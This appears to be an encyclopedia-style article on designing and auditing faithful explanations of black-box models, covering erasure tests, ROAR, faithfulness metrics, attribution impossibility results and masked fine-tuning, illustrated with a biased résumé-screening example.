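# Designing black-box models so their explanations can be audited after training

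## What it means to audit a model's explanations

In machine learning, an explanation is a statement of why a model gave a particular output, such as a ranking of the words in the input or a reason written out in sentences. In an explanation audit, someone other than the explanation's producer checks whether it is true of the model in use. Auditing is hardest for black-box models, chiefly large neural networks, whose workings are too complicated to read directly. Engineers usually train such a model first and look for explanations afterwards. A smaller line of research changes the training so that claims about the finished model's reasons can be tested directly, even though the model is still a black box.

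*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a company that screens job applications with a language model to show why explanations are worth having. The model rejects a résumé, and an explanation tool lists the words that counted most in the decision. The top word is "Woman", from the line "Member of Woman's Chess Club". A fairness statistic covers only the attributes that somebody thought to record, while a list of words can reveal a bias that nobody anticipated. The paper cites investigations of real hiring systems. One hospital accepted only candidates with programming experience for a job entering patient data, and applicants for a clerk's post failed unless they mentioned floor-buffing, which no standard fairness audit looks for.

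The list of words is only a claim about the model, though, and it could be wrong. Perhaps the model rejected this applicant over a gap in employment, and the tool ranked "Woman" first by mistake. Or the tool could have listed the gap and missed "Woman" when the model did rely on it. Nobody can check the list against a known right answer. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who already knew what was important to the model wouldn't need to estimate it.

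### Faithfulness, plausibility and the erasure test

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually does, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Their example is a system with an extra component trained on human-written reasons to write its own. The component can become very good at sounding like a person giving a reason, but nothing in its training ties the text to the model's computation. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where explanations have legal consequences; an implausible one at least prompts someone to check it.

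Plausibility can't decide between the two explanations in the résumé example. Anyone who has read about biased hiring software would find "woman" plausible, and any recruiter would find an employment gap plausible. Choosing between them requires measuring faithfulness, and researchers have not yet settled how to do that. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they can measure faithfulness only through proxies, each with its own assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

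Researchers have tested importance measures more heavily than any other kind of explanation. These measures score or rank the features of an input by how much they mattered to the output. A gradient measure calculates how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each feature. An occlusion measure hides one feature at a time and records how much the output changes. Different measures often rank the features of the same input differently, so at least some of the rankings must be wrong.

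The erasure test is the usual proxy for checking an explanation. Suppose a model scores a 200-word résumé and an explanation tool ranks all the words by importance. An auditor removes the top 20 words and records how much the model's score changes, then restores them and repeats the test with several random sets of 20 words. If the top-ranked words drove the decision, removing them should change the score more than removing random words does. With text, "removing" a word normally means replacing it with a mask token, which keeps the input the same length.

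An ordinary model isn't trained on résumés with words removed. Such a résumé is an out-of-distribution input, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to it may be arbitrary. The score may change because the model relied on "Woman" or because the sentences are now broken.

Comparing the result with random removal does not correct for this, because the two methods remove different words. If an explanation happened to favour verbs, removing the words it picked would break more sentences than removing random words, and the explanation could pass the test for that reason alone.

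Hooker and colleagues tested how removing pixels affects ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier was right 76.68% of the time on intact photographs, but only 0.5% of the time when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value. When they trained new copies of the network on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to name the object was evidently still in the picture, so lost information cannot by itself explain the drop.

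### Removing features and retraining

That experiment also suggests a remedy, which Hooker and colleagues called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The auditor computes importance scores for every image in the training and test sets, replaces the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with a constant, and repeats this for larger shares up to 90%. For each share, the auditor trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. If accuracy falls further than it does after removing the same share of pixels at random, the top-ranked pixels were informative.

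The popular methods, plain gradients and integrated gradients, did no better than picking pixels at random, and often did worse. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of steps from a blank input to the real one, which takes more computation than a plain gradient. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient estimates, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance, did far better than random picking.

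A poor ROAR result is ambiguous, however. Consider the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." A faithful explanation might rank "great" as the most important word. After ROAR masks "great" throughout the data, the retrained model learns to use "liked" instead, so accuracy holds up and the explanation looks useless. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) fixed this with Recursive ROAR, which masks the top 10% of words, retrains the model, recomputes the importance scores on the *new* model, masks the next 10%, and so on, leaving earlier masks in place. If the importance measure is faithful, it ranks "liked" first in the second round, and that word is then masked too.

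The result is a curve of model performance against the share of words masked, with a second curve for random masking. To reduce the pair to one number, they take the area between the curves as a fraction of the largest area that could be there:

$$\text{RACU}=\frac{\sum_i \tfrac12 (r_{i+1}-r_i)\,[(b_i-p_i)+(b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})]}{\sum_i \tfrac12 (r_{i+1}-r_i)\,[(b_i-b_I)+(b_{i+1}-b_I)]}$$

Here $r_i$ is the share of words masked at step $i$, $p_i$ is performance after masking the words the explanation selects, $b_i$ is performance after masking random words, and $b_I$ is performance with everything masked. A score of zero means the explanation does no better than chance. A score of 100% means masking the first few words removed all the information the model could use.

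In tests of four importance measures on eight datasets with two kinds of network, no measure was consistently best. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients scored 56.7% with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, but −13.9% with an older recurrent network, clearly worse than guessing. With RoBERTa, it was the best method on SNLI and the worst on all three synthetic question-answering tasks. A company therefore has to test an explanation method on its own model and task rather than rely on the method's reputation, which makes the resources needed for retraining important.

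The most obvious drawback of retraining is the computing time it takes. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 modified datasets, for a total of 2,700 training runs. The 540 include datasets from a companion experiment that kept the important pixels and discarded the rest. For text, Madsen's *How Do We Explain AI and Ensure the Explanation Is True?* gives a figure of ten retrainings for every combination of dataset and explanation. That much retraining is practical only for small models.

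A subtler problem is that Recursive ROAR can leak the correct label. It computes importance with respect to the right answer, because masking words that support a wrong answer would improve performance and confuse the result. Suppose "bad" is a strong sign of a negative review. The procedure masks "bad" in the negative reviews but may leave it in the positive ones. Any review that still contains "bad" must then be positive, and the retrained model learns this, so its performance rises even though information has been removed. Madsen and colleagues saw this as a slight rise for RoBERTa on one of the synthetic tasks, at 60% masked. They argue that leakage can only make an explanation look less faithful than it is. Even so, it undoes part of the benefit of recursion, because a disappointing curve could again mean something other than an unfaithful explanation.

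For an auditor, the most serious drawback of retraining is that it replaces the model being audited. The applicant wants to know why *this* model rejected her, but ROAR tests a series of other models with the same architecture. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and Madsen and colleagues describe their own metric as applying to the architecture rather than to any particular trained model.

A toy problem that Hooker and colleagues used to defend retraining shows that a model can depend on features that carry no information about the answer. Only four of the sixteen features in their artificial data were informative, and they deliberately ranked the other twelve as most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as those twelve were removed, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all twelve were gone, which they count as a success for ROAR. But all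 sixteen features also share a common noise term, and a linear model fitted to the full data will generally put weight on the twelve uninformative features to subtract that noise. The original model therefore did depend on them, although the retrained models could do without them. ROAR gave the right answer about which features were informative in the data, but the wrong answer about which ones the original model was using.

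Later work found that the scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to any model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred importance maps for images. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The cause seems to be the shape of the removed region. On a dataset of bird photographs, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy when half of each image was removed as scattered random pixels, but 28% when half was removed as one random rectangle, although neither choice used any information about the network. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best-scoring methods tended to remove whole objects, so shape may also explain part of those methods' advantage.

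### Should anyone explain a black box at all?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using inherently interpretable models instead, whose designers constrain the architecture so that part of the computation serves as the explanation. She argues that post-hoc explanations, which are computed for models trained without regard to being explained, "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the person receiving it can't tell which case is theirs.

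Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that draws on more than 130 factors and that American judges use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its outputs, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks this may well be false. Age and criminal history correlate with race, so a simple model can imitate the scores by using race even if COMPAS doesn't use it. A short rule list does about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Rudin therefore proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require vendors to report how well interpretable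 models do on the same task.

Rudin's "must be wrong" argument is strongest against the kind of explanation she mainly has in mind, a second model that imitates the first. It is weaker against a narrow claim about one decision. "These five words moved the score more than any other five" can be exactly true without reproducing the model. Rudin would reply that such a claim explains little. She shows an image classifier whose heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. They show which parts of the picture the network uses, but not how it uses them. This objection is fair, and it limits what any audit of importance measures can deliver. Still, an applicant who could establish that "Woman" moved her score would learn something useful.

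Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must also be verified. Attention, which computes explicit weights over parts of a text, was for years the standard example of a built-in explanation. But in the classic designs, those weights apply to the outputs of a recurrent network, which has already mixed information between words, so a high weight at the position of "Woman" may reflect information from neighbouring words.

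The main argument for post-hoc methods is that black boxes are already in use. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) notes that courts may need an explanation of a model after it has done harm, when it is too late to have built a different one. Post-hoc methods also suit bank regulators, who already check models after they are finished, and they cannot reduce performance because they leave the model unchanged. Many firms also have no staff who could build a custom interpretable model. Rudin concedes this last point, and that some interpretable models need heavy computation, but argues that in high-stakes work a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time.

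Being able to run an explanation method on any model is no evidence that its output is true. By 2024, Madsen was no longer satisfied with either post-hoc or intrinsic methods. In a position paper that year, he and his colleagues described post-hoc research as a cycle in which one group proposes a method and another debunks it. Probing is a typical case. Researchers trained small classifiers to find grammatical properties inside language models and took success as a sign that the models had learned grammar, until others found equally high correlations in untrained models.

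The argument over accuracy has narrowed since Rudin wrote. Her claim that interpretability need not reduce accuracy was always firmest for tables of meaningful features, such as age and number of priors, rather than for free text such as a résumé. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys language models with built-in interpretable structure and reports that some now perform competitively. It also lists drawbacks for every family of designs, usually some loss of expressive power or a harder training problem. Some recent designs protect performance by letting information flow around the interpretable part through a side channel, which makes the model slightly opaque again.

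### Three ways to prepare a black box for explanation

Like Rudin, Madsen and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably explain a model that wasn't designed to be explained, but they want to keep general-purpose architectures, as her opponents do. Their position paper therefore describes three ways to change training instead.

The most familiar design is the self-explaining model, which outputs both a prediction and an explanation of it, as a chatbot does when a user asks for its reasons. The appeal is that the same weights produce both, so the explanation could in principle draw on everything that went into the prediction. The design assumes that training can teach a model to describe its own reasoning accurately, and that doing so will not harm its ordinary predictions. The first is a very strong assumption, because the people who supply the examples of good explanations do not know how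 the model works, so training rewards whatever convinces them. The 2024 position paper identified no known way to make self-explanations faithful.

A second design fixes an explanation method in advance and trains the model until that method describes it accurately. In many versions, the explanation selects part of the input, and the model has to predict from that part alone. Training needs a faithfulness score that an optimiser can use, usually a relaxed approximation of the real one. The design assumes that this approximation is close enough and that the model loses no accuracy during training.

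Early attempts trained an explaining network and a predicting network together, and the explainer learned to encode the answer. In an extreme case, an explainer allowed to pass on only three tokens of a résumé could pass on three commas for "reject" and three full stops for "accept". The predictor would score perfectly even though the explanation was worthless. Later versions train the two separately or replace the explaining network with a fixed algorithm, but explanations may still be wrong on out-of-distribution inputs.

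The remaining design aims only to make the erasure test work. A faithfulness measurable model is trained so that anyone can measure the faithfulness of a whole class of explanations on that same model, without retraining. For importance measures, this means hiding a random share of the words in some training examples so that the model learns to handle masked inputs. Support for masked inputs is then a diagnostic hook, a capability trained into the model so that people can test claims about its behaviour directly. The assumptions are that adding the hook does not reduce ordinary accuracy, and that a résumé with masked words resembles the inputs the model was trained on. Using such a model to find good explanations, and not only to reject bad ones, also requires a computationally feasible way to search for the ranking that scores best.

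This approach is the most modest of the three because a faithfulness measurable model doesn't come with an explanation. It does give the rejected applicant's lawyer a fair way to check one. The lawyer can mask "Woman", then mask other words instead, and compare the scores from the same model that rejected the applicant. If "Woman" passes, it is important in the erasure test's sense, which is only one of the senses a court or an employer might have in mind.

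## Choosing what an explanation claims and how to test it

When the rejected applicant's lawyer masks "Woman" and the score falls, this confirms one claim, that the model could not have reached its original score without this word. People might also take a list of important words to mean that these words alone would have been enough for a rejection, or that the number beside each word predicts how far the score would fall without it. One of these claims can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own test.

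The designer has to choose the test before training the model, because the test determines which diagnostic hook the model needs. An auditor can test whether the model needed the word "Woman" in a 200-word résumé by masking that word, and whether "Woman" was enough on its own by masking the other 199. A model trained only on lightly masked résumés can handle one masked word, but its output may be arbitrary when almost every word is masked. If the auditor instead replaces "Woman" with "Man", the résumé is still complete, so the model doesn't need training on masked résumés.

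### Three tests and a worked example

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three established tests. All three use a score $s(x)$ that is higher when the model more strongly supports the output in question, here a rejection.

DeYoung and colleagues introduced sufficiency and comprehensiveness in 2020 for explanations that name a set of words, $R$. Sufficiency is the part of the score that disappears when the model sees only the named words:

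$$\text{SUFF}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

Here $x^{R}$ is the input with everything except $R$ removed. Lower is better, because a low value means that the named words nearly reproduce the score by themselves. Comprehensiveness is the part of the score that disappears when the auditor deletes the named words and keeps the rest:

$$\text{COMP}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Higher is better here, since a large drop means the model depended on those words.

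Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies to an explanation $\phi$ that gives every feature a number. The numbers should predict how far the score falls when the auditor changes the input:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\right)^2\right]$$

$I$ is a change drawn at random from a distribution the auditor chooses. If the input records each word as 1 when present and 0 when absent, $I$ marks the words to remove, and $\phi^{\top}I$ is the sum of their importance scores. Infidelity is the average squared error when $\phi^{\top}I$ is used to predict how much the model's output falls after the change, so lower is better.

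Suppose a hiring model looks at only three features of a résumé: the word "Woman" (A), the word "sorority" (B) and a gap in employment (C). The rejection score starts at 0.2, increases by 0.4 if A, B or both are present, and increases by 0.3 if C is present. An applicant whose résumé has all three features therefore gets a score of 0.9.

| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this feature | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
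|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Woman" (A) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Employment gap (C) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

"Woman" is the better explanation by sufficiency, but the employment gap is better by comprehensiveness, because deleting "Woman" changes nothing while "sorority" is still there. An auditor who relied on comprehensiveness and deleted one word at a time would find a value of 0 for both words, and might clear a model that adds 0.4 to the rejection score of anyone who mentions either.

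When explanations contain two features, the best one still depends on the metric. "Woman" plus the employment gap reproduces the full score, so its sufficiency is 0, the best possible value. But the pair with the highest comprehensiveness, 0.4, is "Woman" plus "sorority".

Infidelity can rank the same two explanations differently depending on how many features the auditor removes at a time. Suppose one explanation scores three features (0, 0, 0.3) and another scores them (0.2, 0.2, 0.3). If the auditor removes one feature at a time, the first explanation predicts every drop exactly, and the second has an infidelity of about 0.027. If the auditor removes two at a time, the first does worse, at 0.053 against 0.027, because it predicts no change when "Woman" and "sorority" are both removed.

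These reversals can occur even in ordinary models. Shanklin and colleagues built a four-feature model in which adding a feature never lowers the score. They applied all three tests to the same three candidate explanations, and each test ranked a different candidate first. The candidate with zero infidelity ranked last on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

### Different claims or bad metrics?

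Shanklin and colleagues describe a test by three choices, which together make up its faithfulness specification. The designer chooses which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements. In symbols,

$$\text{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\left[\ell(\omega;s)\right]$$

where $e$ is the explanation, $\nu$ generates the comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ judges each response and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results. For comprehensiveness, the only comparison is the input without the named words, the judgement is the drop in score, and there is nothing to combine. For infidelity, the comparisons are random changes, the judgement is the squared prediction error with a minus sign, and the designer takes the mean.

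They rewrote eight published criteria in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations, and sorted them into three groups:

- Correspondence: the importance scores should predict or track changes in the model's score. Infidelity belongs here, along with a measure of the correlation between predicted and actual changes.
- Dependence: disturbing the named features should move the score. Comprehensiveness belongs here.
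- Retained support or invariance: the named features should keep the score high on their own, or disturbing the others should leave it alone. Sufficiency belongs here.

Criteria within a group can still differ. Comprehensiveness credits only a fall in the score, while another dependence test, the prediction gap on important features, counts changes in either direction. If the word "fluent" had been holding the applicant's rejection score down, deleting it would raise the score, so the word would count as important under the prediction gap but reduce comprehensiveness. The framework covers only tests on a fixed model, so it excludes ROAR, which retrains the model.

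Shanklin and colleagues argue that all eight criteria share one idea of faithfulness, namely that an explanation's claim about the model should be accurate. But a list of words doesn't state a definite claim. Its accuracy can't be checked until someone decides whether it means "the model needed these words" or "these words were enough". The requirement is therefore incomplete, and the disagreement arises because people who choose different metrics complete it in different ways.

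The rival view is that some metrics are simply worse than others. Shanklin and colleagues cite Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who concluded in 2025 that some metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and Chan and colleagues, who compared metrics in 2022 by how often each rated faithful explanations above random ones. If metrics differed only in quality, researchers could find the best one and discard the others.

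The hiring example counts against that. Its formula is fully specified and the scores contain no measurement error, yet sufficiency and comprehensiveness still rank different explanations highest, so more careful measurement could not reconcile them.

The rival view is right, however, that a metric can also measure its own target badly. On an ordinary model, the comprehensiveness score partly reflects the broken sentences that deletion leaves behind. Blurring improved the ROAR scores of Song and colleagues' importance maps, but it is hard to think of a claim under which the blurred maps would be more faithful.

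Shanklin and colleagues' conclusion is also partly built into their framework, which allows only tests that judge an explanation by the model's scores. This excludes the view that a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation. The researchers recognise that rival ideas of faithfulness are possible, and claim only to have explained the disagreement for importance scores and selected words.

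Even with that limit, if the choice of test helps determine which explanation is judged best, a company could run several tests and publish the most flattering result. Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting the specification and the reasons for it. Those reasons can come from the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose, as they illustrate with credit-denial notices. Building a hook for a particular test commits the company to that test early, but the company could still build hooks for several.

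### Agreement and validity

The two kinds of failure correspond roughly to two conditions that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set for a faithful explanation. Their employer, Guide Labs, trained the language model Steerling-8B to meet these and other conditions.

The condition they call agreement is that the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out. An intervention might be masking a word or changing one of the model's internal variables. If $\Delta\ell$ is the observed change in the model's score for an output and $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ is the change that the explanation implies, agreement requires

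$$|\Delta\ell-\hat{\Delta}\ell|\leq\xi$$

for a tolerance $\xi$. This is a correspondence test, like infidelity, but stricter in one respect. Infidelity averages the errors, so an explanation can do well despite a rare large miss, while agreement limits the error on every intervention.

A test is valid only if training exposed the model to the altered inputs or internal states that the test uses, or explicitly prepared the model for them. For input words, masking during training meets this condition. When changing internal variables, the auditor must keep them within the range of values they took in training.

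Madsen and colleagues use the two conditions to diagnose the common kinds of post-hoc explanation. Occlusion with an arbitrary replacement fails on validity, because the model has never seen such inputs. They classify the other failures as failures of agreement:

- A probe can show that the model's activations contain some information, but the model may never use it. Removing the information might then change nothing.
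- A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a finished model's activations from a small number of active features. A feature can be useful for rebuilding them without affecting the model's output.
- A gradient describes the response to a tiny change, and deleting a word is a large one.
- A chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning, may give a reason unconnected to the computation behind the answer. Changing the stated reason might then leave the answer as it was.

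This diagnosis is useful, but whether an explanation satisfies agreement depends on which interventions are tested. A gradient agrees with the model very well if the changes are small enough. In the hiring example, the scores (0, 0, 0.3) exactly match the effect of removing any one feature. But the scores for "Woman" and "sorority" add up to 0, while the true drop from removing both is 0.4.

An explanation can also agree with a test simply because both use the same intervention. For example, an occlusion score is the change in output after removing one word, so an auditor who removes the same word will almost certainly find the same change. An audit of agreement should therefore include interventions that the explanation method did not use.

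### What importance scores cannot reveal

In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) assess explanations across many decisions instead of altering a single input. Their consistency score is the probability that two inputs with the same explanation also receive the same prediction. They also define "sufficiency" differently from DeYoung. If a model's explanation for rejecting one résumé is "contains the word 'Woman'", sufficiency is the probability that the model also rejects other résumés containing the word, including those it explains differently.

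Both scores depend on the inputs the model receives in use. Dasgupta and colleagues note that an explanation that ignores marsupials might be reasonable for an animal recogniser used in North America but not for one used in Australia. They also prove that auditors cannot verify a system whose explanations achieve no compression, which roughly means that the explanations hardly ever repeat. For example, if every applicant receives a unique explanation, the auditor has no matching cases to compare.

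SHAP, a popular importance measure, uses a rule from game theory to divide the difference between the model's output and an average output among the features. The importance scores always add up to that difference, so SHAP has perfect consistency, meaning that two inputs with identical scores must have the same output. The same adding-up property makes SHAP unreliable for many of the questions people use it to answer, so its perfect consistency is not strong evidence of faithfulness.

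Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, call that property completeness:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}f(X)$$

where $f$ is the model and $\mu$ is a baseline, such as the training data or a blank input. Their theorem covers every method that has completeness and a further property, linearity. Linearity means that if the model just adds up separate effects of each feature, a feature gets the same importance score as it would if it were considered alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

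Suppose a loan model uses only income, and its approval score is 0.2 at the baseline income of zero and 0.6 at the applicant's income of $50,000. Completeness requires the importance of income to be 0.4, the difference between the two scores. The score may still be rising at $50,000, or it may have peaked at $45,000 and begun to fall, but the importance is 0.4 in both cases. The applicant therefore can't use it to determine whether earning slightly more would help, because that depends on the slope at her current income, and the importance measures the total change from the baseline.

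The proof extends this idea to models with many features. However the model behaves near the applicant, someone constructing a counterexample can change its behavior farther away to give a feature any chosen importance score. Two models can therefore respond in opposite ways to a small change in that feature and still give it the same score.

Bilodeau and colleagues need two assumptions to construct such models. The first is that the feature can vary over a range around the applicant's value, and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest. The second is that the class of possible models includes ones that combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption.

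The theorem treats the user as someone deciding between two hypotheses, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". Specificity is how reliably the user accepts the first when it is true, and sensitivity is how reliably the user rejects it when the other is true. Both refer to the worst case over all the models in the class. For any rule that uses only the importance scores,

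$$\text{specificity}\leq 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 on each, so no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

A worst-case theorem may not reflect how the methods perform on real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested the methods on 20 examples for each network, checking whether importance scores showed which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

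*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds another such result, proving that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that they largely move together. The proof starts from the Rashomon property, under which equally good models can rank the features differently. The result is mainly a reason not to carry a ranking over from one training run to another. It matters less to an auditor who examines one deployed model.

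Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their question precisely and then test the model directly. To find out whether small changes to a feature affect the output, users make many such changes and check the output each time. With enough evaluations, this always works if there is a limit on how steeply the output can change, but the number needed rises exponentially with the number of features. In the paper's example, an auditor checks whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. Catching over 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms takes about 20,000 evaluations. By the same formula, checking a single pixel would take five.

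It takes only two evaluations to test whether a hiring model that reads text would score a résumé differently without a given word, one with the word and one without it. The theorem as proved does not cover words that are either present or absent, but importance scores can mislead there too. In the hiring example, SHAP would give "Woman" an importance score of 0.2 if the baseline had none of the three features, yet deleting "Woman" alone does not change the model's output. Comparing the two outputs directly avoids this mistake, provided the model responds meaningfully to a résumé with a word missing.

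### Matching the test to the purpose

The right question to ask of an explanation depends on who will use it. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen et al., 2022) contrasts a loan applicant with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a list of features without false positives, because acting on a listed feature should change the outcome. The scientist can weed out false positives and worries more about features the list leaves out. An engineer looking for bugs usually has needs closer to the scientist's.

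A drop in the score may not be enough for someone contesting a decision, so the applicant's lawyer should test whether the decision changes. Suppose the hiring company rejects everyone who scores above 0.55. Removing the employment gap lowers the applicant's score substantially, from 0.9 to 0.6, but she is still rejected. Removing "Woman" and "sorority" together lowers it to 0.5, and she is no longer rejected.

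Subhash and colleagues describe checking for bias by changing a protected attribute, such as gender, and nothing else. This is easy when gender is a column in a table, but in a résumé, replacing "Woman" with "Man" would have no effect if "sorority" remained. The auditor therefore has to find all the markers and change them together. Sufficiency is a useful second check because it can reveal a marker's effect when a duplicate would otherwise hide it.

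| Purpose | Claim to test | Suitable test | What training must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | The model depends on these features, alone or together | Comprehensiveness for groups of features; infidelity if engineers will use the scores to predict the effect of a change | Inputs with varying numbers of features masked |
| Contesting a decision | The decision would have been different without this item | Mask or correct the item and see whether the decision changes | Lightly masked inputs; nothing extra if the corrected input looks normal |
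| Detecting bias | A protected attribute affects the score | Change all markers of the attribute together; check the sufficiency of each marker | Nothing extra for realistic replacements; heavily masked inputs for sufficiency |

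## Training a model to handle missing inputs, and checking that it does

When the rejected applicant's lawyer masks "Woman", the test is fair only if the hiring model has learned to handle masked words. Some models get a little of this training before they are given a task. A masked language model such as RoBERTa, for example, learns language by guessing hidden words from the words around them. But developers usually hide only 12% or 15% of the text at that stage, while an erasure test may hide anything from one word to the whole résumé. The hiring company then fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on labelled résumés. Those résumés contain no masks, so the model is likely to forget how to handle them.

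Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2024) proposes hiding words during fine-tuning as well. The procedure, called masked fine-tuning, builds on earlier work with text, and the paper combines it with two checks on the finished model.

### How ordinary models respond to gaps

A convolutional image network such as ResNet-50 can't skip part of a picture. It slides small filters across the whole image, so an auditor who wants to remove a region has to fill it with something, usually black pixels. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out squares in photographs and found that ResNet-50 often responded to the pattern of black squares instead of the rest of the picture. They called this missingness bias. For example, the network labelled a partly hidden flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff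 dwelling", depending on which squares were missing. Once they had hidden a quarter of each image, most of the network's predictions were unrelated to what was still visible.

Missingness bias also makes explanations unreliable. LIME, a popular importance measure, switches regions of an image off and on and scores each region by its effect on the output. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours for the switched-off regions. The regions ranked highest under different colours agreed little more than randomly chosen regions would.

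An erasure test then compared four explanations of ResNet-50's predictions: one from the network itself, one from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from a different kind of network, and a random one. Removing the regions each explanation ranked highest changed ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate for all four, so an auditor could not have used the test to tell the real explanation from the random one.

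A vision transformer avoids much of this. It cuts the image into patches and treats each patch as a separate token, so an auditor can drop a patch without putting anything in its place. When Jain and colleagues repeated the erasure test on a vision transformer, its own explanation did clearly better than the other three. They also retrained both models on images with a random half of the squares missing, which made ResNet-50's predictions much more stable but made little difference to the transformer.

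Most language models are also transformers, but dropping words from their input is not safe unless they have been trained for it. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-2, an early text generator trained only on complete passages. When its only input was the word "the", marked as standing somewhere other than at the start of the passage, its top prediction for the next word was another "the".

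The way an auditor removes words also affects the model's accuracy. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, removed the same random words from the inputs of ordinary text classifiers in five ways. Accuracy stayed highest when they replaced the words with the mask token or made the attention mechanism ignore them. Deleting the words outright or setting their internal representations to zero often did worse. Filling each gap with plausible words from another language model and averaging the predictions was regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best method, although it sounds the most principled.

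If the score falls when "Woman" is removed, only the removal could have caused the fall. Hase and colleagues accept that, for a single trained model, even an arbitrary response is therefore a real response to the change. They object to explanations based on such responses because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data.

Suppose someone trains a model to rate the sentiment of single words, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with the mask token. Every explanation depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, which never appeared in the training data. That output depends largely on the model's starting weights and training settings. Retraining with a different random seed could change every explanation, even if the model learned the same things about words.

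### Learning from incomplete inputs

The remedy is to hide random words in some of the training examples and keep the original labels. A résumé that the company rejected keeps the label "reject" even when most of its words are missing, and the model learns to make the best guess it can from the rest. For a classifier, training on such examples maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\log f(y\mid x_S)\right]$$

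where $x$ is the complete input, $y$ is its label, $S$ is a random choice of words to keep, $x_S$ is the input with only those words visible, and $f(y\mid x_S)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Vafa and colleagues train language models on a version of this objective. They cite a proof that the best possible solution is the true conditional probability, $f(y\mid x_S)=p(y\mid x_S)$. For the hiring model, that is the share of rejections among all résumés that match the visible words.

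If the choice of which words to hide depends on the label, the remaining words can reveal the label, as sometimes happens in Recursive ROAR. Choosing the words at random avoids this problem.

The formula also shows what a masked score means. A well-trained model does not treat the masked word as if the applicant had never written it. It averages over the words that could be in the gap. Suppose the model would give a résumé a rejection score of 0.9 with "Woman" in the gap and 0.5 with any other word. Suppose also that 80% of the résumés that match the visible words have "Woman" there, perhaps because the rest of the line makes it easy to guess. The ideal masked score is then

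$$0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.5=0.82$$

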